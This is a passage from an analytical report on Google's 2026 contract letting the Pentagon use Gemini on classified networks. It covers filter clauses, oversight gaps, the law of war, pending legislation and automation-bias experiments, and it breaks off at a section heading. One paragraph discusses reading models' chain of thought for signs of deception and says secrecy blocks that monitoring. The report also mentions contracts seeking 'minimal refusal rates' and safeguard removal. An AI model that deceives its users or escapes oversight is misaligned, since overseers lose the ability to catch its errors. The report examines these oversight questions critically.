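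The Pentagon at least considered going that far with another supplier. A contract document that The Intercept obtained describes OpenAI "Mission Models" with "minimal refusal rates". A government lawyer confirmed that this was the signed version, then withdrew that confirmation hours later. OpenAI says the Pentagon proposed the phrase in a draft and the company rejected it. A Pentagon spokesperson said no active contract with OpenAI contains it. Heidy Khlaaf, chief scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, thinks the phrase probably meant "little or no safeguards".

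No comparable document about Gemini has come out, but under the filter clause the Pentagon could ask Google for the same thing at any time. Bullock reads the contract as requiring Google to remove any technical safeguard that stops the Pentagon from doing something lawful. That may go slightly further than the reported wording, because agreeing to help adjust a filter doesn't necessarily mean agreeing to remove it.

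### How OpenAI's terms differ

OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* (2026) includes an extract from the company's contract for classified work. The table compares that extract with what reporters have learned about Google's contract.

| Subject | Google, as reported | OpenAI, as the company describes it |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted use | "Any lawful government purpose" | "All lawful purposes", in line with operational requirements and established safety protocols |
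| Autonomous weapons | Gemini "should not" serve them, or select targets, without appropriate oversight | The model "will not" independently direct them where law or Pentagon policy requires human control |
| Safety filters | Google helps adjust them on request | OpenAI keeps "full discretion" |
| Company staff | Nothing reported | Engineers and safety researchers with security clearances take part |
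| Later changes to law or policy | Nothing reported | The rules in force at signing still apply |
| If the Pentagon breaks the terms | Nothing reported | OpenAI could end the contract |

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a research professor at the Centre for the Future of Intelligence, told Nolan that Google's agreement appeared "strictly weaker" on the available evidence. Bullock said that OpenAI's contract seemed to guarantee that the Pentagon would not use the models for certain kinds of domestic surveillance, and that Google's lacked even that. He also warned that OpenAI had published only part of its contract and that the rest might undermine its assurances.

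"Strictly" may be too strong for weapons. OpenAI's promise applies only where law or Pentagon policy already requires human control, so it adds little beyond holding the Pentagon to the rules as they stood in early 2026. Google's sentence doesn't depend on those rules, and it mentions target selection, which OpenAI's published clause does not. If Google's sentence were binding, it could restrict the Pentagon more than OpenAI's does. But it probably isn't binding, and OpenAI says it kept control of its filters, so Ó hÉigeartaigh's conclusion holds in practice.

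OpenAI's safeguards are also weaker than the company suggests. OpenAI says its cloud-only contract rules out fully autonomous weapons because they would need a model running on the weapon itself. But its model, like Gemini, could still send targets to an armed drone from a data centre. OpenAI also says its classifiers will help it independently verify that nobody crosses its limits. A classifier might detect a request to steer a drone, but it can't show whether an officer read a target file before signing it.

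OpenAI's contract also bars the model from taking over high-stakes decisions that require a human's approval, but the model may still write the file that the human approves. Both contracts would therefore allow the kind of targeting support that reporters linked to Gemini.

### What Google and the Pentagon replied

Google's spokesperson told Axios that the company remained committed to a "private and public sector consensus" against domestic mass surveillance and autonomous weaponry "without appropriate human oversight". The spokesperson used nearly the same wording as the contract, but left out the reference to target selection and did not answer Bullock's objection that nobody could enforce it.

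On the day of the signing, Kent Walker, Google's president of global affairs, wrote in a routine internal newsletter that Google supported "the consensus that has emerged in the field regarding lawful use of AI". Transformer reported that he did not mention a deal. The next day, after the news broke, he told staff in a memo, "We have proudly worked with defence departments", according to the Financial Times' *Google told staff it is ‘proud’ of Pentagon AI contract*. A DeepMind researcher told Nolan that the company's internal memo on military partnerships never explicitly acknowledged the agreement.

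Google had a better defence than the ones it gave. OpenAI and xAI had already accepted similar terms, so the Pentagon could have had a capable model without Google. Anthropic's treatment had also shown that refusing could seriously harm a company. These are good reasons to sign, but they don't make the human oversight any stronger.

Google also says it reviews public-sector contracts against its AI principles. According to EconoTimes, the principles call for human oversight, testing, and respect for international law and human rights. From 2018 they also included a pledge not to build AI for weapons, which Google removed in February 2025. Alex Turner, a research scientist who left Google DeepMind over the Pentagon deal, criticises the current version in *Why I left Google DeepMind* (Turner, 2026). He writes that Google now asks whether a project's benefits substantially outweigh its harms,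 and that nobody can violate a principle of "I'll decide when I see it". Case-by-case judgment is defensible, since a flat ban on weapons work would also exclude missile defence. But Google has to know how Gemini will be used to judge each case, and permission for any lawful purpose doesn't specify the use.

The Pentagon has maintained, as it did in its dispute with Anthropic, that it will not use AI for fully autonomous weapons or mass domestic spying, according to IBTimes UK's *Google Brushes Off Staff Revolt Over 'Proudly' Signing Trump Pentagon AI Deal*. The Decoder, however, reported that the Pentagon had not ruled out fully autonomous weapons. Both reports can be right if officials have no plan to build such weapons with these models but refuse to promise that they never will.

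The rest of the Pentagon's answer concerns authority. According to the technology newsletter Platformer, the Pentagon compares an AI company's restrictions to a supplier telling the military that it can't fly a particular aircraft on a particular mission. This is a strong argument against letting Google approve strikes, but a weaker one against writing down what human approval must involve, because a clear standard would leave every decision about a strike with the Pentagon. Platformer objects that with almost no federal law on military AI, "lawful" allows nearly anything.

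### The agreements of July 2025

The government has released more about the Pentagon's original agreements with the four AI companies. The Intercept's *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* describes more than 400 pages, many heavily redacted, that the outlet obtained through a Freedom of Information Act lawsuit. In July 2025 Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI agreed to build prototypes that would "improve military advantage, military utility, or enhance military decision making". The intended uses included warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence.

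The companies agreed to do more than deliver software. The Pentagon could give them test data, its plans for adopting AI and briefings on military missions and threats. In return, they would advise on its AI strategy, report on how their models performed and predict what future models might do. Google would also brief officials on how adversaries use AI and lead seminars on deploying it responsibly. Engineers and policy experts from all four companies would join tabletop exercises, in which participants talk through how they would respond to each stage of a simulated crisis.

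The companies also agreed to forecast risks, including those of unreleased models, so that the Pentagon could avoid "strategic surprise". Khlaaf objects that a company has a conflict of interest when it reports on the risks of its own products. She told The Intercept that the forecasts so far have offered little evidence and tend to stress risks that suit the companies, such as an AI arms race. She prefers independent assessments.

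She is right that the Pentagon should not depend on a seller's claims when lives are at stake. The companies' forecasts could still be useful, because Google's engineers know things about Gemini that outsiders would take months to discover. For example, a warning that Gemini often misreads night-time drone images would help an officer approving targets based on them. But someone outside Google would have to test how often this happens, and the officer would have to hear about it.

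The Intercept found no section on oversight in the documents it received about Google and xAI. OpenAI's amendment of 27 February 2026 has a section headed "System Oversight", but the government blacked out all of it. The amendment also allows OpenAI's engineers to work in "warfighting support settings", including the commands that run operations. These engineers might notice misuse, but their job there is to help the military use the model.

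Google's papers have no oversight section, but this is weak evidence about the April deal because the papers don't include Google's agreement for classified networks. In September 2026 The Intercept was still waiting for the government to hand over that agreement. On 24 October EconoTimes was still attributing the purpose clause to The Information, which suggests that the text was not yet public. The Decoder reported that a spokesperson described the classified deal as an extension of an agreement from November, so the July papers may not be the contract that Google amended.

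### What can Google see or refuse on a classified network?

The employees who wrote to Pichai in April focused on what Google would be able to know. Quartz (2026) reported that they called rejecting all classified work "the only way to guarantee" that the company would not become associated with harmful uses. The Next Web's *Google's AI researchers told management to refuse classified military work* reported that more than 20 directors and vice presidents signed the letter, and summarised it as arguing that "trust us" would be the only guardrail.

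Turner guesses that Google supplies servers that run Gemini inside a secure government cluster with no connection back to the company. The Pentagon's software would send requests to those servers, so Google's description of the deal as "API access" would be accurate, but Google would not see the requests. Turner calls the description misleading because it might suggest that requests pass through Google's computers, where the company could screen them. His guess fits the air-gapped systems that Google sells, and Judge Lin found that Anthropic could not see what military users typed into Claude.

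A supplier may learn little about how the military used its tools, even after a disaster. Bloomberg asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, whether the military had used the company's tools in the strike on the Iranian school, and he said he did not know, according to The Intercept. Google's engineers would presumably have the same problem if they wanted to find out whether Gemini had mislabelled a building. Google could not correct the fault or warn other users unless the Pentagon told it what had happened.

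Turner is also concerned about the "chain of thought", the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. Developers read it for signs that a model is deceiving its users, though it is an imperfect record of how the model reached its answer. Google's specialists would not see it on a classified network, and Turner doubts that the military will have people trained to read it instead. The Pentagon could train some, but the reported clauses don't require it to, and an officer checking a target file is unlikely to have the time or expertise to interpret the reasoning.

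Supervision is possible despite secrecy. Google could have asked to place staff with security clearances alongside the users, as OpenAI says it does, or asked for independent auditors with access to the records. Before Google signed the contract, Turner wrote a 25-page proposal that included contract language and a review body, overseen by Google's chief scientist, to advise on such deals. The body could delay a contract by at most ten days, and if management overruled it, the company would have to tell its AI staff in a yearly report. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, told Turner to have two senior policy staff evaluate the proposal. Turner heard no verdict from them before Google signed. He admits that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but thinks Google could then have declined the deal.

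Google has more power to refuse before a model reaches the Pentagon. In February it withdrew from the contest to build voice control for drone swarms after an internal ethics review, which Bloomberg found in company records. OpenAI, Palantir and xAI had also advanced in the contest, according to BGR's *Google Stopped Its Campaign To Build America's Next-Gen Drone Swarms*. A Google spokesperson said the company wanted to focus on "initiatives where our models are most effective". That may be part of the reason, but the timing suggests the ethics review mattered.

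Turner takes the withdrawal as a sign that Google's ethics review can sometimes stop a project. The reviewers in that case knew what the Pentagon wanted to build. Under the April deal, an officer who starts using Gemini to rank targets doesn't have to submit a proposal to Google, so reviewers have nothing to reject. Google could perhaps decline to supply a newer model or renew the contract, though the reported terms don't cover either. A version already running on the Pentagon's network would presumably keep working in the meantime.

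### Protest and resignations

Employees had far less influence in 2026 than in 2018, when about 4,000 of them signed the petition against Project Maven. The April letter had roughly a thousand signatures by early May. A former employee who resigned over Maven told Nolan that Google had since shut down its internal social network and many mailing lists, and that layoffs had weakened the staff's position. Turner learned of the signing from a group chat at 11.45 p.m. In May, DeepMind staff in Britain began campaigning for what would be the first union at a leading AI laboratory, as reported in *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts* (Nolan, 2026).

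Turner called the contract "aspirational language with no legal restrictions" on the day the news broke. He later wrote that he might have stayed a few more months had Google not signed. René Mayrhofer, a director responsible for Android platform security, resigned in June and said that management had "lost its moral compass". Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had left by early August. Dean had signed a 2018 pledge against lethal autonomous weapons and publicly supported Anthropic in court. However, Turner, who had pressed Dean to stop the deal, acknowledges that no public information links Dean's departure to it.

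Andreas Kirsch and Sofia Liguori left in October. In April, Kirsch had called the contract's safeguards "meaningless weasel words". Liguori, who joined DeepMind in 2023 to work on routing electricity more efficiently, also objected to Google's work for Israel's military. In *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (Biddle, 2026), she said she could no longer help build technology that "automatically makes it easier to escalate the brutality of war".

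According to EconoTimes, the BBC reported that other staff had left or were preparing to, but gave no total. The resignations are good evidence that some of Google's researchers don't trust its oversight, but they reveal little about how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Turner spent months campaigning inside the company and describes the dispute in great detail, but his essay contains no example of Gemini being used on a classified network.

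## What do US policy and the law of war require, and who enforces it?

Google's contract lets the Pentagon use Gemini for any lawful purpose, so most limits on its use have to come from Pentagon policy and the law of war. The policy is mainly about weapons and barely covers software that advises the people using them. The law of war applies to every attack, whatever software helped prepare it, but its duties are general and the military mostly polices itself.

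### Does the Pentagon's weapons policy cover advice?

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapon systems, including remotely piloted armed drones. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

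Pentagon policy on autonomous weapons doesn't require a person to approve every shot. Kelley Sayler of the Congressional Research Service reads it as requiring broader human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use a weapon (cited in Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). The policy never used the phrase "human in the loop" before 2023, according to CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*. Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 rewrite added ethical principles, a flowchart and a working group, but no major new limits.

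"Appropriate" has no formal definition either. US diplomats told the United Nations in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate because the right level of judgment depends on the circumstances, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*. This is partly reasonable, since a ship's gun firing at incoming missiles needs less human involvement than a drone searching a town. But without a definition, it is very hard for an outsider to show that the Pentagon got the level wrong.

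A new autonomous weapon normally has to pass two reviews, one before formal development and one before forces use it. Each review requires approval from three senior officials, including the under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The deputy defence secretary can waive the reviews for an urgent military need. Human Rights Watch (2023) urged the Pentagon to limit these waivers and noted that the directive doesn't apply to the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

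A language model that writes target files seems to fall outside these requirements. The directive classifies a weapon by whether an operator or the weapon selects the target. When an officer signs a file that Gemini wrote, the officer selected the target on paper, and any review of the bomb would not cover Gemini. The reviews should apply if the file went to an armed drone without anyone's approval.

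Just Security says it is unclear how the directive applies to AI agents that plan and recommend attacks, and recommends that the Pentagon clarify this in its next update. DiNapoli (2026) proposes a bigger change in *The End of the Loop*. He argues that the Pentagon should judge AI by how much control people keep over the whole process, rather than by whether a human is in or on the loop. This test would suit Gemini better because it would cover advice as well as the final step.

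### An update due in September

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which President Trump issued on 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive. The deadline was 3 September, and the Pentagon does not appear to have published a new version since. A 2023 law requires it to brief Congress's defence committees within 30 days of any change, so they could learn of one before the public does.

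The memorandum requires AI systems to be reliable and controllable, and orders standard testing methods within 120 days. It also makes commanders "responsible and accountable", but that sentence is about privacy, civil liberties and other constitutional protections, and doesn't specifically address a commander who approves a bad target. The memorandum also directs agencies to ensure that no company can disable an AI system, or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. This reinforces the clause in Google's contract that denies the company a veto.

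Hegseth's January 2026 AI strategy puts much more emphasis on speed. Basumallik and colleagues quote its claim that the "risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting a model to do what people intend. Toh and Ayoub (2026), in *The Business of Military AI*, quote the Pentagon's demand for models "free from usage policy constraints" that might limit lawful military work.

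Adopting better tools quickly can protect soldiers, for example by spotting an ambush they would otherwise have missed. But the strategy weighs the risk of a model's faults against the risk of delay, even though different people may bear those risks. If Gemini mislabels a grain store, the people inside suffer the consequences of the Pentagon's haste and get none of the benefit.

### Distinction, proportionality and precaution

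The law of war limits attacks through three main duties, which are set out most fully in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty. The United States signed the protocol but never ratified it. The US government still accepts the basic duties, and the Pentagon's law-of-war manual includes them.

**Distinction** means that attackers may aim only at fighters, civilians taking a direct part in the fighting, and military objectives. Military objectives are objects that contribute effectively to military action and whose destruction offers a definite military advantage, such as an ammunition depot but not a grain store that feeds a town. Under the Pentagon's manual, commanders have had to presume since 2023 that people and objects are protected unless the available information indicates otherwise.

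Under the rule of **proportionality**, a commander must not attack even a lawful target if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage expected. No formula determines what is excessive. Ten expected civilian deaths might be excessive for destroying a depot that holds a few crates of rifle rounds, but not for destroying one that is supplying an imminent assault on a city.

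**Precaution** requires attackers to do what is feasible to verify the target and to reduce harm to civilians, for example by choosing a smaller bomb or striking at night when a nearby market is closed. They must also call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military or that the harm would be excessive. "Feasible" means practicable in the circumstances, so attackers must do more when they have a week to plan a strike than when they are striking a gun that is already firing.

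These duties fall on people. Planners and commanders have to verify the target and weigh the harm, and the crew has to stop the attack if the facts change. The government is responsible for violations by its forces. Gemini can't bear a legal duty, so the blame doesn't shift to it when it gives a wrong answer.

### What a commander has to check

Suppose a commander receives a one-page summary from Gemini the day before a planned strike, describing the target warehouse as an "ammunition depot with nightly deliveries". She doesn't have to read all the reports behind it. Commanders have long relied on their staff's summaries, and their legal responsibility depends on what they knew or could reasonably have found out at the time.

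She does need a sound basis for believing that the warehouse is a depot. At a minimum, she or someone on her staff should know what evidence identifies it as one, how old that evidence is, and who is likely to be near the building at the time of the strike. If the strike is a day away, an analyst has time to review the latest images and the key reports. That check is feasible, so the duty of precaution almost certainly requires it. If mortar fire were coming from the warehouse, there might be only minutes to check, but soldiers could see the fire for themselves.

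She also has to know something about the tool, such as how often it leaves a warning out of a translated report. If nobody has measured this, she can't reasonably treat its page as equal to an experienced analyst's, however well written it is.

The hardest case is when the military had information that the commander never saw. Suppose one report mentioned families sheltering in the warehouse, and the software failed to retrieve it. The commander may have acted reasonably based on what she was shown. But the military chose the software and decided how much checking to do, so it shouldn't be able to excuse the strike by saying that its own system missed the warning. The duty to verify exists to prevent errors like the failure to check an outdated label before the Minab school strike, whether or not a language model is involved.

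Toh and Ayoub write that commanders and operators are generally supposed to confirm AI-generated targets independently, but may defer to the software too readily. A commander who did so in good faith would probably not be guilty of a war crime, which usually requires intent or at least recklessness. An attack could therefore break the law, or kill civilians without breaking it, and no individual would go to prison. This gap exists without AI, but a model widens it by giving everyone involved a plausible document to rely on.

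### The Red Cross and the military lawyers

The International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes and monitors respect for the Geneva Conventions, accepts that AI could help commanders protect civilians. It insists that such tools must support human judgment, not replace it, and that people must have enough time and understanding to carry out their legal duties. In 2021 it also called for new binding rules on autonomous weapons, including bans on unpredictable ones and on those that target people.

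In *Out of the Loop* (2013), Michael Schmitt, a former US Air Force lawyer, and Jeffrey Thurnher, a US Army lawyer, argued that autonomous weapons are not unlawful in themselves and that a ban could deny commanders tools that might reduce civilian harm. Their argument is stronger for software that only advises, since a person still makes the decision. A model can search 500 reports for any mention of a clinic when a tired analyst would stop at 50. Because the law requires every feasible precaution, a staff with a reliable tool for finding civilians might even have a duty to use it.

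That argument depends mostly on the word "reliable". The same model can find the clinic in one file and invent a depot in another, and using it for the first task doesn't justify trusting it with the second. The Red Cross and the lawyers agree that the legal duties belong to people. They disagree mostly about whether existing law is enough to make people perform those duties, and the enforcement record supports the Red Cross's position.

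The limit to "lawful" uses therefore rules out using Gemini for deliberate attacks on civilians, attacks expected to cause excessive civilian harm, and attacks launched without feasible checks. It allows nearly every use that reporters linked to the model. Gemini may summarise intelligence, nominate and rank targets, and recommend weapons, provided that the people involved meet their duties. The law of war has no general rule that sets an accuracy rate for such software or a minimum time for reviewing its advice. US law also does not prohibit lethal autonomous weapons, as US Senator Warren (2026) pointed out in a letter to Hegseth.

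### Who tests the software?

The Pentagon's Director of Operational Test and Evaluation is the official best placed to check whether Gemini works in realistic conditions. The office reports separately from the programmes that buy weapons, which makes it harder for a programme's managers to hide bad results. But the Pentagon's latest budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026). Checking Gemini also requires expertise in assessing the risk to civilians, and Toh and Ayoub say the department has sharply reduced its work on that.

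Congress has ordered a broader check on the AI models the Pentagon uses. Basumallik and colleagues report that a Pentagon team has until June 2027 to finish a standard method for assessing them, and until January 2028 to assess the major systems. Gemini could therefore spend 20 months on classified networks under the April deal before the team has to finish assessing it. A system counts as "major" if it has at least 500 users a year. Gemini as a whole easily meets that threshold, but a targeting tool built on it for a staff of 40 might not if the team counts each tool separately. The threshold spares the team from assessing trivial software, but it could also exempt some of the most dangerous uses.

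The Pentagon's inspector general can audit programmes and investigate misconduct, including on classified systems. The defence secretary can block an inquiry on certain national security grounds, but Congress must be told. An inspector general is most useful after something has gone wrong, and would need records of what Gemini wrote and what the officer looked at before signing. If the software doesn't save those records, investigators may learn little more than which officer signed.

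Reuters reported on 3 December that Google is also among six companies that promised the White House they would hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. These audits are unlikely to reveal much about classified military use. An auditor can inspect Google's safety procedures, but would need the Pentagon's permission to see what officers ask Gemini on a classified network.

### What Congress has asked, and what it may require

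Warren, a Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, sent her letter on 6 July 2026. She asked for the full contracts with Google and the other seven companies in the Pentagon's 1 May announcement. She also asked how the Pentagon decides what level of human judgment is "appropriate", whether it uses AI at any stage of target selection, how it validates AI-generated targeting information, and how it compares the accuracy of different companies' models. She wanted answers by 20 July, unclassified as far as possible.

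These are good questions, particularly the one about validation, because the Pentagon could describe its method without revealing any targets. But a letter from one senator can't compel an answer, and Warren complained that the Pentagon had given no details of the contracts in response to earlier requests. The next day, the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren's *Warren Presses DoD for Answers on Military AI Contracts* (2026) announced that she had also asked Google and six of the other companies to publish their contracts. Google's was apparently still unpublished in late October.

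Congress has stronger powers over weapons that fall under Directive 3000.09. The Pentagon must notify the defence committees within 30 days of waiving the directive and explain why, and report each year on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves or deploys. But if the directive doesn't cover Gemini's advice, the Pentagon needs no waiver to use it and has nothing to report under these rules.

The defence bill for fiscal 2027 could change this. The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its version on 10 June. The Arms Control Association reports that the text would require systems to record target selection data and logic, give operators enough information to monitor what is happening, and let them intervene. It would also create a database of failures and near misses. The records would be more useful to investigators than another promise of human judgment, because they could show whether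 anyone questioned the model's answer.

The committee's text largely follows a bill by two Democrats, Chris Coons and Jack Reed. Unlike the directive, the U.S. Senate's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026* (2026), as they introduced it, explicitly covers an "artificial intelligence capability" as well as weapons. It would require legal review, realistic testing, and monitoring for changes that could make the system fail. This is the clearest attempt so far to bring advisory software under the rules, but the draft has several weaknesses:

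- It rates a weapon's risk by the danger to human life, but rates an AI capability mainly by whether it uses private data or would disrupt its mission if it failed. A tool that writes target files could kill people by working smoothly and being wrong.
- It exempts autonomous and semi-autonomous systems "that are not weapon systems". A Pentagon lawyer could argue that this covers Gemini, though that reading would undercut the bill's repeated references to AI capabilities.
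- Approval lasts three years and extends to any "substantially similar variant". Google could release several versions of Gemini in that time, and two versions can look alike on paper while making different mistakes. A separate clause on testing changes would help, if the testing office has the staff to apply it.
- Its reviews are the job of the under secretary for research and engineering. That is currently Emil Michael, who has championed the Pentagon's use of AI.

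The committee also adopted parts of Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act* (2026). The bill defines the "use of force" as applying kinetic force against a target. Under that definition, a duty to exercise judgment over force most naturally applies to the strike. It might not cover the analyst who accepted Gemini's description of the warehouse two days earlier.

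Both Republicans and Democrats support some limit on military AI. According to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic Fears Lead to Proposed Ban on AI Killer Robots, Spying* (2026), the Senate draft would essentially ban using AI to launch nuclear weapons, or to apply lethal force without appropriate human judgment. Vice President JD Vance told US Air Force Academy graduates that decisions over life and death "must be made by humans and not machines" (Rocco, *VP Vance Calls for Human Control Over Lethal Weapons in AI Era*). But a commander who signs a file without reading it would still satisfy that principle, so a politician can support it without supporting any particular check.

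The House version is less detailed. It would give the Pentagon a year to update its policy and would require procedures for identifying who is responsible for authorising, supervising and ending the use of force. These procedures would help investigators find out who approved a strike, but would not ensure that the person had time to check it. The House Armed Services Committee's *FY27 NDAA CITI Print* also lists a programme for reporting AI incidents and a framework for deploying models rapidly.

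Neither version was law by mid-October. The Senate withdrew a motion to take up its bill on 23 July, according to BillTrack50 (2026). *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization* (Cooper and Burke, 2026) compared the text the full House had passed with one that had only cleared the Senate committee. The two chambers must agree on a single text before it can go to the president, and their differences over AI are large enough that the stricter provisions could be dropped.

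### Would five seconds help?

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), by Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes requiring at least five seconds between a machine's recommendation to use lethal force and the attack. Commanders could waive the rule if they notify Congress, and it would exempt defences that have to react faster, such as systems that shoot down incoming rockets.

The number comes partly from research on drivers taking back control of automated cars. With less than about three seconds, drivers could not build even a minimal understanding of the traffic around them. More time improved their understanding, but it helped less after about seven seconds. ARI's *Minutes to Seconds to Machines Running the Whole Show* calls this a close civilian analogy, given the limited research on weapons. The analogy is closest for an operator watching a drone's live video, but it is a poor guide to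 reviewing target files, because a driver can see the road, while an officer reading Gemini's summary may need to find an image that isn't on the screen.

The rule would stop software from firing immediately after it selects a target and would make human review the default for most attacks on people and vehicles. Inspectors could measure compliance, and the pause for review might let an operator notice a simple mistake, such as a marker placed over a friendly base.

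ARI's main example shows that five seconds may not be enough for an operator to prevent an error. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, a US Patriot air-defence battery shot down a British Tornado jet. The operator had less than ten seconds between detection and impact and did not prevent the error. ARI admits that the case doesn't prove that five seconds would have helped, and it describes human control as practically meaningless when the whole engagement lasts ten seconds or less. It defends the rule by arguing that judgment requires time, and that operators also need training and a display that shows the basis for the recommendation.

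The rule has a different weakness when applied to targeting support, because it measures the delay before an attack and not the attention a person gives to the evidence. If Gemini nominates a depot on Monday and a crew bombs it on Tuesday, a day has passed, possibly without anyone checking the nomination. An officer could also approve 1,000 targets in 83 minutes at five seconds each. If 20 recommendations arrived together and their five-second clocks ran at the same time, the officer would have a quarter of a second for each.

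A better rule for planned strikes would require someone to open the original evidence, record why it supports the identification, and check for civilians before a commander signs. This would take minutes or hours, so the rule would need exceptions for troops under fire. ARI's second proposal would partly help by having companies document a system's known failures and appropriate uses before they win a contract. The officer would then at least know where to look for mistakes, though automation bias would remain.

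### The talks at the United Nations

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. A group of government experts has been negotiating draft text. The UN's *New Agenda for Peace* set a goal of concluding a binding treaty by 2026, but Just Security reported in July 2026 that the talks had not met their core goals, partly because governments disagree about how to define the weapons. Decisions need consensus, so one country can block a text that most others support.

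A treaty could still limit the Pentagon's use of Gemini if the United States joined it, because "any lawful government purpose" would then exclude whatever the treaty banned. But the talks are about autonomous weapons, and a ban on those would probably allow Gemini to write a file that leads an officer to attack.

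## Do people catch a machine's mistakes when they must approve its advice?

People catch some of a machine's mistakes, but they miss more when the machine is usually right, when they are in a hurry, and when they have nothing else to check its answer against. An officer who approves target files written by Gemini could easily face all three conditions at once. The main experiments with a military task used much simpler advice than a language model gives, and the cases from real wars are disputed or partly secret, so nobody can yet say what share of Gemini's mistakes an officer would catch.

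### Why people stop checking

Automation bias leads to errors of commission and errors of omission. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice, for example by signing a file that mislabels a grain store as a depot. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. An officer might not look for a clinic near a target because the software hasn't flagged one.

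People trust a machine more as it succeeds. If a model gets 2 per cent of its target files wrong, an officer who thoroughly checks her first 50 files has a 36 per cent chance of finding no mistakes. If she finds none, more thorough checks will seem like a waste of time. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied.

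A better model can therefore make its users worse at catching the mistakes that remain, though it may still be worth having. Suppose it makes 10 mistakes per 1,000 files instead of 50, and the officer's catch rate falls from 80 per cent to 40. The number she misses drops only from 10 to 6, even though the model makes a fifth as many mistakes.

Time pressure makes this worse because accepting advice is usually quicker than rejecting it. The officer only has to sign a file to accept it, but to reject it she has to find a reason and probably explain it to a commander who is waiting for targets.

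She also needs something to check the file against. If she has only the model's summary, rereading it won't reveal that the model misread a report. A second officer with the same summary will probably miss the same error, so requiring two signatures may add little protection.

People can also trust a machine too little, which researchers call algorithm aversion. In 1988 the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner and killed all 290 people on board. According to Kahn and her co-authors, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, trusted their own mistaken judgment instead. Simply telling officers to distrust the software would therefore be bad advice.

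### Friend or enemy in ten seconds

*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023; journal version 2024) reports the largest experiment on automation bias in a military setting. Horowitz and Kahn recruited 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's planes from an enemy's by the shape of the wings and tail. They then had seven or ten seconds to identify each of ten partly hidden planes. After most answers, they received advice from an AI or a human analyst, which was right or wrong at random, and could then change their answer.

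People with the least background in AI changed their answers about 20 per cent of the time after an AI advised them. The rate rose to 25 per cent among people with a moderate background and fell to 16 per cent among those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge of AI makes people overconfident in it, and that they learn its limits as they find out more.

This is plausible, but the percentages measure how often people changed their answers, not how often they were wrong to do so. Participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 of five practice planes, and guessing would get 2.5. Someone who is nearly guessing has good reason to follow a tool that the researchers describe as well tested. The result is weak evidence about how trained analysts would behave, because they should do much better than chance without help.

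Kahn and her co-authors partly addressed this in May 2025, when they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier experiment who were also aged 25 or under and had attended university. The cadets got 77 per cent of the practice planes right, and the civilians got 52 per cent.

On the easier planes, where participants could see enough to check the answer themselves, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 per cent of all trials, including those in which the AI was right, and the civilians did so in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age and practice scores, the rates were 8.3 per cent for cadets and 18.2 per cent for civilians.

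The researchers also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 per cent of trials, which would make distrust a far bigger problem than trust. This figure is almost certainly too high. The researchers counted 516 trials, close to the total of about 524 expected for all easier planes with AI advice (236 cadets, five easier planes each, and advice in four of nine conditions). They therefore seem to have included trials in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, received matching advice and kept the answer would then count as having rejected the advice.

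The cadets changed their answers 8.5 per cent of the time when the researchers described the AI or analyst advising them as extensively tested, and 4.6 per cent when they described it as still in testing. For the civilians the difference was negligible. This is encouraging for the military because it suggests that trained people adjust their trust when they know how reliable a tool is, but it only helps if someone has measured that reliability and told them the truth about it.

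Mistakes would be harder to catch in a targeting cell. The cadets committed to an answer before they saw the AI's and had a guide to check it against, while an officer who opens a finished target file sees the model's conclusion first. The experiment's advice was also wrong about half the time, so the cadets had less reason to trust it than officers would have to trust a tool that had been reliable for months. But an officer with an hour and the original images would have a big advantage over a cadet with ten seconds. Experienced officers might do better or worse than cadets, and the researchers recommend testing them too.

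Neither experiment used a language model. The AI gave only a label, friend or enemy, whereas Gemini can write a page of reasons like a good analyst's. Those reasons could help an officer find a mistake if they cite a report she can open, but they could also persuade her not to look. Kahn and colleagues cite research suggesting that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, particularly among people who know little about AI. The research also suggests that designs work best when they make users verify the answer independently.

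### The Patriot shootdowns

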